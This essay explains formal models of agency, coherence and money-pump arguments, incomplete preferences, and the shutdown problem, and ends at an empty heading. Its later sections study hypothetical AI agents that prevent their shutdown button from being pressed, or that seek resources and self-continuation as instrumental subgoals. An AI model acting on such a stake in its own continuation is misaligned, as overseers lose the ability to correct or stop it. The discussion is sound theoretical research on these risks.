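# When formal models of agency are equivalent and when translation between them fails

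## Four formal models of an agent and what it means to translate between them

Formally, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a language model that books flights. Four mathematical models of agents recur in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The models come from economics, decision theory and computer science. A preference ordering specifies which outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, are at least as good as which others. A utility function assigns each outcome a number. A reward function assigns a number to each step of an interaction, and the numbers add up over time. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation.

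Authors often move between the four models without comment. For example, they apply a theorem about agents that maximise utility to systems trained on rewards, or treat an observed policy as evidence of what the agent wants. Both moves rely on a translation, a rule that turns every description in one formal language into a description in another. A translation preserves some features of an agent and may lose others, which matters if the argument depends on the lost features.

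### One decision problem in four descriptions

A delivery robot stands at its dock on the ground floor of a clinic with a parcel for an office upstairs. It can take the stairs, take the lift or stay. The stairs always bring it to the landing, where it hands over the parcel at the next time step. The lift brings it to the landing three times in four and otherwise jams between floors. If the robot stays, the office closes and the parcel waits until tomorrow.

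These rules form the environment, which determines what the agent observes next, given everything so far and the action it takes. A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some point, such as "dock, lift, jam" or "dock, stairs, landing, handover". Papers on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually call a complete history a trajectory.

Each choice at the dock produces a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. Taking the stairs always leads to delivery, taking the lift leads to delivery with probability ¾ and a jam with probability ¼, and staying always leaves the robot idle. Ines, who manages the clinic, prefers delivery to an idle robot and an idle robot to a jam. She ranks the stairs first, the lift second and staying third. Her ranking of these and all other lotteries over the three outcomes is a preference ordering.

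A utility function replaces the ranking with numbers. Let delivery have utility 3, the idle robot 1 and the jam −1. The expected utility of the lift is then ¾ × 3 + ¼ × (−1) = 2. This lies between 3 for the stairs and 1 for staying, so the numbers reproduce Ines's ranking. The outcomes here are end states, but they could also be whole histories, and then delivery by lift and delivery by stairs could have different utilities.

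A reward function spreads the numbers over time. The robot receives 6 when it hands over the parcel, 1 when it stays at the dock, −1 when the lift jams and 0 at any other step. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = ½, the handover contributes 3 to the return because it comes one step late. The expected returns of stairs, lift and staying are again 3, 2 and 1. The discount factor is as much a part of the description as the rewards are, because with γ = 1/10 the handover contributes only 0.6, and staying has a higher expected return than taking the stairs or the lift. All these rewards are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the latest step.

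The policy is the barest of the four descriptions. It specifies what the agent does in each situation, such as "at the dock, take the stairs; on the landing, hand over the parcel," without giving a reason. Policies may be random and may depend on the whole history, though much of reinforcement learning theory considers only policies that depend on the current state. The expected return of a policy is the average return over the histories it produces.

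### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The step from Ines's ranking to her utilities rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for a finite set of outcomes. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the agent's preferences never run in a cycle.
- Continuity: a small change in probabilities never causes an abrupt reversal of preference.
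- Independence: if one mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the agent's preference between them stays as it was.

If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that the functions that represent the same preferences in this way are exactly those of the form au + b, with a greater than 0. Whether a rational agent has to obey the axioms is a separate dispute.

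Mathematicians call a result of this kind a representation theorem. The blog post *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) identifies the compression as the interesting part, since one number per outcome encodes the preferences over all of the uncountably many lotteries. It also describes a theorem by Leonard Savage that starts without probabilities. Savage's gambles depend on an unknown state of the world, and his axioms yield both the probabilities and the utilities.

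The uniqueness clause shows which features of the utilities are meaningful. Adding 1 to each of Ines's utilities and dividing by 4 gives 1 for delivery, ½ for the idle robot and 0 for the jam. The original 3 for delivery has no meaning by itself, but the ½ means that Ines is indifferent between an idle robot and an even gamble between delivery and a jam. Her colleague Karl has utilities of 3, 2 and −5 for the same outcomes. Rescaled to the same range, they are 1, ⅞ and 0, so Karl wants a ⅞ chance of delivery before he will risk a jam. He and Ines rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they disagree about the lift because its success rate of ¾ is high enough for her and too low for him.

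| Policy | Delivery / idle / jam | Expected utility for Ines | Expected utility for Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 1 / 0 / 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lift | ¾ / 0 / ¼ | 2 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 | 2 |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had single decisions in mind, but their theorem does not specify what an outcome is. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, note that it applies unchanged to sequential problems if the outcomes are a finite set of complete histories. It then gives one number for each history. The four axioms do not split that number into a reward for each step, and the Markov Reward Theorem needs a further axiom to do so.

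### In what respect two descriptions agree

Ines's ranking, her utilities and her rewards look like one goal in three notations. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) frames this idea using the distinction in linguistics between a sentence's form (its syntax) and its meaning (its semantics). "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but share a meaning. Abel and Ho treat reward as form. A reward of 7 has no meaning until somebody has settled how rewards combine into a value and how that value ranks policies. Its meaning is then the resulting preference over policies. Two utility functions mean the same thing when they refer to the same ordering.

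This framework separates the question of which meanings a given form can express from the question of which changes of form preserve the meaning. On the first question, some preferences over policies cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Abel and Ho do not hold to a single definition of meaning. They usually identify it with an ordering over policies, but when they discuss changes to a reward function, they treat the optimal behaviour as the meaning to be preserved. Ines and Karl have different goals if the goal is the ordering, but the same goal if it is the optimal behaviour, since both want the robot on the stairs.

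Calling two descriptions equivalent therefore requires specifying the level at which they agree. The least demanding level is having the same best policy in one environment. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that any policy in any environment can be made optimal by a reward function that assigns 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to every other. A robot that climbs stairs is thus optimal for the goal of climbing stairs, and equally for the goals of Ines and of Karl. A reward function cannot always reproduce a given ranking of policies, however. In a two-state example from the same paper, an agent has four deterministic policies, and any reward function that gives three of them equal value must give the fourth that value too, so none can rank the fourth above three equally good ones.

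#### The same ranking of all policies

Two descriptions that rank all policies alike also share their best policies. But two descriptions can share a best policy and rank the others differently, as in the table, where the same three policies have returns of 3, 2, 1 under one description and 3, 1, 2 under the other. This difference matters when a learner fails to find the best policy. Suppose the robot's training never gets it up the stairs. With Ines's numbers it will use the lift, and one in four of its trips will end in a jam. With Karl's it will stay at the dock and have no jams, even though the two sets of numbers are equivalent for a perfect optimiser.

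For this reason, Subramani and colleagues compare ways of specifying goals by the policy rankings they can express. They argue that when training cannot reach an optimum, a goal that expresses the desired ranking is more likely to give a useful training signal than one that only has the desired optimum. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) similarly suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking, since practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy.

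For finite environments the mathematics is complete. By a theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions give the same ranking in an environment exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- potential shaping, which means choosing a number Φ(s) for each state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′;
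- moving reward between the possible results of an action while its average stays fixed.

Reward functions that need only share their best policies can differ far more freely.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if adding a bonus reward F never changes the set of best policies, whatever the original reward, then it also preserves the entire ranking of policies. If the original reward is zero everywhere, all policies are best. They must all remain best under F alone, so F gives every policy the same expected return. Adding F to any other reward therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A guarantee that the best policies stay the same is much weaker than a guarantee about the ranking if it covers only one original reward.

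#### The same ranking in every environment

A translation between reward functions can preserve the ranking of actions in one environment but change it in another. Ines's reward function subtracts 1 whenever the lift jams, which happens on a quarter of the robot's trips. An engineer might simplify this to a fixed penalty of ¼ for every lift trip. In the clinic, the expected returns remain 3, 2 and 1. But suppose the lift ages until it reaches the landing on only 45% of trips. The original reward function then gives the lift an expected return of 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 = 0.8, below the 1 for staying. The simplified one gives it 0.45 × 3 − 0.25 = 1.1, above the return for staying, because the engineer built the old jam rate into the reward function.

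Textbooks routinely simplify a reward that depends on the next state by replacing it with its average. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that the two versions are equivalent only relative to one set of transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function that matches the true one perfectly in one environment can have any average values in a new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ.

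Potential shaping does not have this weakness. In any history, it adds an amount to the return when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves, so the return changes only by the potential of the initial state, which no policy can affect. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore treats rewards that differ by shaping as equivalent even when the dynamics change. Multiplying a reward by a positive number is equally safe under such a change.

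The phrase "in all environments" can mislead because it may allow a different translation for each environment. Subramani and colleagues split a decision problem into an environment and an objective, and compare 17 ways of writing objectives. By their definition, one way can express another if, in each environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. Flat charges pass this test because, for every condition of the lift, some flat charge reproduces Ines's ranking, even though no single flat charge works for all conditions. An argument about an agent that keeps one fixed goal across environments needs a single translation that works in all of them.

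#### The same result for a limited learner

Agreement on every ranking in every environment does not determine how hard a goal is to learn. Many reward functions induce the same optimal behaviour, but *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) reports that some lead to it faster. In experiments with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state by trial and error, agents learned the target behaviour faster when penalised for every step than when rewarded for reaching the goal. Sowerby recommends rewards that widen the gap between the best action and the others, and rewards that let the agent choose well without looking far ahead. The environments were small enough to list every state in a table, so the experiments establish that the effect exists but give little evidence of its size in large systems.

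Limited numerical precision can also undo an equivalence. Subramani and colleagues prove that any utility function over histories can be rewritten as a function of a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The construction picks the rewards so that every history has a different sum, which the function then maps to that history's utility. This is exact in theory, but they acknowledge that a computer, which stores numbers to a finite number of digits, gives sufficiently similar histories the same sum.

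People meet the same difficulty in daily life. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. The two mean nearly the same thing, but the second is probably better to plan from, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

#### The same behaviour when the agent is part of its environment

So far the environment has responded only to the robot's actions. An embedded agent is part of its environment, which can predict, alter or destroy it. Two agents with the same policy may then fare differently. Levine describes an example from the study of programs that read each other's source code. The programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates if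 and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, byte for byte. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate. If one copy is reformatted but still gives the same answer to every opponent, the other will defect against it. The reformatted copy has the same policy and preferences as before, but its environment responds to the text of its program, which none of the four descriptions includes.

### When a theorem carries over

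These levels suggest a test for any argument that takes a theorem from one formal language into another. The theorem carries over only if the translation preserves everything that its assumptions and conclusion use. Replacing Ines's utilities with Karl's preserves the best policy, so the claim "The optimal robot takes the stairs" carries over, but the claim "The robot would rather risk the lift than stay" does not.

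Skalse and colleagues have a formal counterpart to the test, which they developed to find out when data about an agent suffice for a given use. Let f(R) be what the data reveal about a reward function R, and let g(R) be what the user wants to compute. The data suffice if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all pairs of reward functions. In the terms of the test, f is whatever the translation preserves and g is whatever the theorem is about. If f is the ranking of policies and g the set of best policies, the implication holds. Swap them and it fails, with Ines and Karl as the counterexample. The condition also passes down a chain: if f settles g, it settles everything that one can compute from g.

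The condition covers conclusions better than assumptions, which tend to go unstated. Levine sees the classical utility maximiser's need for unbounded computing power as a serious drawback. The agent needs this power because it updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes's rule and maximises expected utility over an exponentially large space of histories. A theorem that depends on this assumption does not apply to a neural network merely because the network was trained with a reward function. Skalse and colleagues' results describe what a learner could infer from infinite data, but a learner with a small data set may be unable to distinguish goals that infinite data would separate.

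Claims about "most" goals need a further check because they depend on a count of goals, and a translation can preserve each goal while changing the count. The best-known example is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most reward functions, in a certain sense, favour keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that "most" here refers to permutations. One reassigns the rewards among the states in every possible way and checks what holds for most of the reassignments.

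Suppose the robot can either enter a storeroom, where it remains, or go upstairs and then choose between two offices. Two of the three end states are upstairs, so if we assign the utilities 1, 2 and 3 to the end states in all six possible ways, going upstairs is best in four. We can also describe the same robot by utilities over histories that include its actions. In the storeroom it can still turn left or right, to no effect, so there are four histories, two in the storeroom and two upstairs. Every utility function over end states has a perfect translation, which gives both storeroom histories the storeroom's utility and preserves the expected utility of every policy. But if we assign four different utilities to the four histories in all 24 possible ways, going upstairs is best in only 12. The majority disappears, even though every goal can be translated, because utility functions over histories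 can also express goals that utility functions over end states cannot, such as preferring to turn left in the storeroom. Permuting the utilities gives those additional goals equal weight.

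## From a preference ordering to a utility function

Ines has utilities for her delivery robot because her preferences satisfy the four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem also implies that if an agent violates even one axiom, no utility function reproduces its preferences.

The theorem gives no reason to expect that a person or a machine obeys the axioms. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI alignment have often supplied a reason with what they call a coherence argument. Its first premise is that, according to certain "coherence theorems", an agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited, meaning that it may make choices that leave it worse off, by its own standards, than others available to it. The second premise is that a sufficiently advanced AI system will avoid such choices. They conclude that such a system will maximise expected utility, and many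 also infer that it will gather resources and resist being shut down.

### The money pump against cyclic preferences

The usual demonstration of exploitation is a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a scholar in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The scholar prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs only $500 each time, but prefers C to A because $1,000 is too much to give up. Starting with A, the scholar pays the dean a $20 bribe to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The scholar then has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

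A scholar who knows the dean's plan can avoid this by backward induction, predicting the last choice first and working back from it. At the third offer, the scholar would pay to get A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave the scholar with A but $60 poorer, and the scholar would rather stop at C.

The dean can still get money from a scholar who plans ahead by changing the offers. He first asks for $20 to go away and leave the scholar with A. If the scholar refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B at no charge, and if the scholar refuses again, to exchange A for C. The scholar would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is really a choice between B and C, and the scholar would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20. The scholar prefers A less $20 and pays, although refusing all three offers would have left the scholar with A for free.

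This version assumes that only the options still available matter to a choice, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. A scholar who resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and did so, would lose nothing. But this would require turning down C at the last offer despite preferring it to A.

### The money pump against incomplete preferences

Completeness fails when an agent has a preferential gap between two options, which means that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Suppose Ines can spend a grant on a second robot with a spare battery (A+), the same robot without the battery (A) or a training course for nurses (B). She prefers A+ to A, but she cannot rank either robot against the course. If she were indifferent between A and B, any improvement to A would make her prefer it to B, so she would prefer A+ to B. She does not, so she is not indifferent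 between A and B.

Ines's choices can hide a gap in her preferences, because she has to spend the grant on something. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look less than fully rational to a machine that learns from the choices. The person may choose differently when offered the same pair twice.

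The money pump against Ines has two steps. She has a voucher for A+, and a supplier offers her B in exchange. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. The supplier then offers A for B, and she may accept again. If she does, she ends up with the robot without the battery when she could have kept the one with it, yet she never acted against a preference. Her preferences permit both trades but do not require either, whereas the scholar's preferences required every step of the second pump.

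### The dispute over coherence theorems

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's is about exploitation. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated (no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none) exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all circumstances. But it presupposes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments that rest on premises about how agents choose, one of which Thornley rejected.

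He proposed that an agent with gaps follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A+, Ines would refuse A and keep the course. Thornley showed that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose only Y and Z remain, and the rule forces the agent to take Z although it prefers Y. Then Y must be worse than some X the agent turned down, and by transitivity Z is worse than X too. An agent with foresight would have seen that everything beyond that point was worse than X, and would have taken X.

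Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, replied in the comments that he could supply the missing axiom himself. Wherever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump, and the agent, having no preference, would have no grounds to object. Thornley answered that the rule gives it grounds to object. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that was not dominated and that nobody could describe as maximising expected utility. He noted that a rock also escapes exploitation, but only because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent with any degree of power can still have gaps in its preferences.

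Another participant pointed out that Thornley had replaced one assumption about preferences with several about foresight and obedience to a rule. Thornley agreed. His argument still refutes the claim that capable agents will develop complete preferences out of mathematical necessity, but it gives no evidence that the agents people build will follow his rule.

Gustafsson's book contains a more demanding pump, meant to force the loss on an agent with gaps. Let A− and A−− be successively worse versions of A, and B− a worse version of B, with every version of A incomparable to every version of B. The agent holds A and knows that it will be offered A−, A−−, B and B−, in that order, until it accepts one.

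1. At the fourth offer the agent could reasonably end up with either A or B−.
2. Refusing the third offer therefore risks B−, which is worse than B, with no prospect of anything the agent prefers to B. A cautious agent takes B.
3. The second offer is then a choice between A−− and B, and the agent could go either way.
4. Refusing the first offer therefore risks A−−, which is worse than A−, with no prospect of anything the agent prefers to A−. A cautious agent takes A−, although four refusals would have kept A.

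The argument again depends on decision-tree separability. An agent that follows Thornley's rule would never take B− after refusing B, so there is no risk at the third offer and the rest of the reasoning fails. Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, which is to stick to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He grants that this rule would block his money pump if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality requires it. B is no longer available by the fourth offer, so the earlier chance to take it is a sunk cost, and he sees nothing irrational in taking B−.

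Gustafsson writes about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument predicts how machines will behave. That prediction fails if an advanced system could follow Thornley's rule, even if rationality does not require it, because the system would then avoid exploitation while keeping the gaps in its preferences. Much depends on completeness, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the form of independence that the theorem needs all use it as a premise.

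### Whether the gaps last

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued instead that incomplete preferences lead agents into dominated strategies. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) set out to refute them with a more general version of Thornley's rule. The agent may pick any plan that is still open and acceptable to it, unless that plan was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcomes. The proof requires only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

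Another worry is that such an agent might fill the gaps in its preferences as it makes choices. Each option it turns down restricts what it may take later, so after enough choices it could behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it does not occur if the agent knows its decision problem in advance. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there, but this does not show that the mule preferred hay.

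Trammelling can occur when unforeseen options turn up, but Petersen proves a limit to it. If the options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, then at least as many options as there are classes will always remain open to arbitrary choice. Ines has one class of robots and one of courses, so the choice between the best robot and the best course stays open however many offers she receives.

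The arguments on the two sides differ mainly in what they assume about foresight and memory:

| Argument or rule | Does the agent foresee the offers? | Do options it has turned down affect later choices? |
|---|---|---|
| First pump against a cycle | No; foresight defeats it | No |
| Second pump against a cycle | Yes | No |
| A+ for B, then B for A | Not needed | No |
| Gustafsson's four offers | Yes | No |
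| Thornley's rule | Yes | Yes |
| Petersen's rule | Yes, with weaker results for unforeseen options | Yes |

### A set of utility functions

Robert Aumann published a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, before this dispute began. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes his view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the utility axioms. Aumann showed that under suitable conditions there is still a single utility function that gives L a higher expected utility than M whenever the agent prefers L to M. The converse fails, since L may have the higher expected utility even though the agent cannot compare the two.

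Later work restored the equivalence by using a set of utility functions. In a theorem of 2004 by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, preferences that satisfy the other axioms correspond to a set U such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)] for every u in U.

Two functions are enough to represent Ines's preferences. Let u₁ give A+, A and B the values 3, 2 and 0, and let u₂ give them 1, 0 and 3. Both rank A+ above A, but u₁ ranks the course, B, below both robots and u₂ ranks it above both, so she cannot compare it with either robot. The set also determines her preferences between gambles. A ¾ chance of A+ with a ¼ chance of B has an expected value of 2.25 under u₁ and 1.5 under u₂, while A has values of 2 and 0. She therefore prefers the gamble to A, even though she cannot compare B with A.

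Averaging the two functions gives 2 for A+, 1.5 for B and 1 for A. The average is a utility function of Aumann's kind and preserves every preference Ines has, but it also ranks the course between the two robots, which she does not. Giving more weight to u₂ would rank the course first.

Such averages explain part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Thornley. If the set of utility functions is finite and randomising is allowed, any choice that no alternative beats under all of the functions also maximises some weighted average of them. So in any one problem that she foresees, Ines behaves as if she were maximising a single utility function. But the weights may differ from problem to problem. She might take B if offered only A+ and B, but take A if she had instead been offered only A and B. No single utility function that puts A+ above A allows both choices, because B would have to be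 worth at least as much as A+ and at most as much as A. A single utility function can therefore represent her behaviour in one environment but not her preferences across environments.

A reward function gives every history a total, and any two totals can be compared. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that designers who specify a goal by reward therefore rule out incomparable values, perhaps including happiness and justice, whether they mean to or not.

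### Optimal policies without a reward function

Even when no reward function can express a goal, there may be a best way to pursue it. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study agents that act for a fixed number of steps and have preferences between lotteries over complete histories. They call a policy optimal if, from every history that can arise, continuing with that policy is at least as good as continuing with any other.

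Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that some policy is best from every point in the interaction. In one counterexample, an agent acts twice and receives a random observation after each action. It generally wants to use a certain action as rarely as possible, but if it is sure that the first step went a particular way, it wants to use that action as often as possible. At the start it cannot be sure, so the best plan never uses the action. Once the first step has gone that way, the best continuation uses it, so no policy is best from both points.

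A weakened form of independence, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency, rules out such reversals. It allows mixing two lotteries with a third to turn a strict preference between them into indifference, which independence forbids, but not to reverse the preference or turn indifference into a strict preference. They prove that with complete, transitive and consistent preferences there is always an optimal policy that involves no randomness. A policy is optimal if there is no history at which the agent would do better by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. When a reward function exists, this condition becomes the Bellman equations, which reinforcement learning uses to compute the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

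Some preferences meet these conditions, but no reward function expresses them. One of the paper's examples involves an unacceptable risk. Suppose the clinic's insurer ranks plans for the robot by expected utility if they carry no risk of a jam. It places all risky plans below these and ranks them only by the probability of a jam. The insurer prefers the stairs to staying at the dock, but is indifferent between the two when each is mixed half and half with a certain jam, which violates independence. In another example, the agent ranks lotteries by one utility function and uses a second only to break ties, which violates continuity.

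However, the theorem does not cover Ines, because all these preferences are complete and hers are not. If her only options are A and B, she has no optimal policy by the paper's definition, since neither option is at least as good as the other. For an agent with incomplete preferences, we can ask only for a policy that no other policy beats, and there may be many of these.

### Agents that allow themselves to be shut down

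Thornley's interest in completeness comes from the problem of designing a useful agent that neither resists nor seeks its own shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons by backward induction and does not care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. If its preferences are complete, it can lack both of these preferences only by being exactly indifferent, and the slightest change in its prospects would break that indifference.

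A small improvement to one option need not turn a preferential gap into a preference. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two trajectories with different shutdown times. Such a robot would rather deliver four parcels than three before a shutdown at noon, but would have no preference between three parcels before noon and seven before evening. Suppose it could interfere with its shutdown button to cut the chance of a noon shutdown from one half to one tenth, but the effort would mean delivering one parcel fewer whether shutdown came at noon or in the evening. Thornley adds a principle that makes the agent reject options that are worse for every shutdown time, so the robot does not interfere with the button.

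In his reply to Petersen, Wentworth argued that an agent with Petersen's rule picks a plan at the outset and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. If the plan is for the button to stay unpressed, the agent will stop its operators from pressing it. Wentworth also compared an agent with a set of utility functions to a committee whose members can strike deals. One member cares about what happens if the button is pressed and another about what happens if it is not, and both might gain from an agreement to have it pressed in some cases and kept unpressed in others. Petersen answered that a single agent with gaps in its preferences is not a group of negotiators, and that Thornley's further conditions are meant to prevent such manipulation. But he had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave under both his rule and those conditions.

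Thorstad objects that technical solutions of this kind impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. He also questions whether the theorem shows that shutdown is hard to achieve. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. A preference for continuing therefore need not determine what an agent does when told to stop.

Benavoli and colleagues approach shutdown differently, by dropping continuity. Their agent gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority over its other tasks, much as in the tie-breaking example, where the second utility function counts only when options tie on the first. Gustafsson regards such priorities as close to exploitable, because an agent with them will accept a fixed loss for an arbitrarily small change in probability. A robot with this priority would give up any number of deliveries to make itself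 even slightly less likely to disobey a shutdown instruction.

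## From any behaviour to a utility function

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rule out many preference orderings, including Ines's once she has a gap in her preferences. But an observer who sees only what an agent does can always describe it as maximising some utility function, because such a function exists for every policy, however erratic. Since this description is available for any behaviour, it conveys very little.

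### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, set out the construction in a blog post that alignment researchers still argue about. Take any policy and let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent scores 1 at each step where it follows the policy and 0 at each step where it departs from it, so the policy maximises U. Shah did not claim the idea as his own. It closely resembles the reward function of 0s and −1s that makes any policy optimal, but his version also covers policies that depend on the whole history.

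The construction can fail when an agent can affect how long the interaction lasts. Suppose the clinic's robot takes the lift every morning, whatever has happened before. One trip in four ends in a jam, and the first jam stops the robot's work. The robot scores 1 per trip, so its expected total is 1 + ¾ + (¾)² + …, which approaches 4. If it called a mechanic on the first morning instead, it would lose one point but could then ride a reliable lift for the other 29 days of the month and score 29, so always taking the lift does not maximise the expected total. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper using the construction pointed out the problem and suggested a remedy, which is to score an agent 0 at every later step once it departs from the policy. Shah agreed and said he had assumed that the interaction never ends. The version with penalties avoids this problem because the policy's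 total is 0 and no total can be higher.

Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". Neither seems to be pursuing anything, yet both maximise a utility function and nobody can exploit them. It is easy to assign such agents the wrong utility function. One commenter worried that a twitching robot might seize resources to avoid breaking down, since a broken robot cannot twitch. An agent that maximised its number of twitches might well do that. Shah had in mind something more like a random number generator connected to motors. It stops twitching when it breaks down, and the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns maximum utility to breaking down exactly when it does.

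He was criticising a version of the coherence argument that he had often heard, particularly the final inference that an agent that maximises expected utility will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals. These are aims that serve almost any final goal, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The inference fails for the twitching robot, which maximises expected utility without acquiring anything.

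Shah later gave a second reason for doubt. A dangerous superintelligent system should be just as dangerous in a deterministic world that it can predict exactly. But in that world the agent never has to choose between lotteries, and the theorem reduces to the claim that its ranking of outcomes contains no cycles. He thought it would be very odd if a threat to humanity followed from this kind of transitivity.

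He similarly argued that a slightly wrong utility function need not lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the error can lead to nothing worse than a stubbed toe. Fear of catastrophe makes sense for errors about broad concepts, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, and it assumes an agent that pursues such concepts as goals.

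### What may count as an outcome

Shah's utility function can fit any behaviour because it assigns values to histories, including the agent's actions. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but the airlines haven't exploited the traveller, who wanted the trip. Similarly, an agent that pays to go round a circle of trades need not have been exploited if it values the history in which it did so.

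Philosophers call this fine individuation of outcomes. If outcomes are individuated finely enough, no behaviour can reveal a cycle of preferences. If someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y can be treated as different outcomes, because the person may care about the difference in time.

If utility depends only on end states, some behaviour fits no utility function. Suppose a robot's only possible end states are delivery, idleness and a jam. It strictly prefers the stairs to the lift. When the stairs are closed, it stays at the dock on days when the lift works 75% of the time, but takes the lift on days when it works only 45% of the time. No utility function over the three states fits these choices. The first requires delivery to be worth more than a jam. The other two make the less reliable lift at least as good as the more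 reliable one, which requires a jam to be worth at least as much as delivery. If utility can depend on the whole history, the contradiction disappears, because idling beside a reliable lift can be worth more than idling beside an unreliable one.

The condition that the robot is not indifferent is necessary because a utility function that gives every state the same value makes every policy optimal, even under the restriction.

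Saying that a system maximises expected utility therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies which differences between outcomes the utility function may use. Several commenters proposed confining it to states of the world, excluding the agent's actions. Shah did not dispute that this restriction has consequences, but he asked why an AI system would have such preferences. In one exchange he wrote the argument as a chain in which an unknown premise leads to rationality over states, which leads to instrumental subgoals. He also considered utility functions over momentary snapshots too narrow. For example, Ines may care whether the robot pushed past a patient on the stairs, even if everything looks the same afterwards.

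### Agents that already have goals

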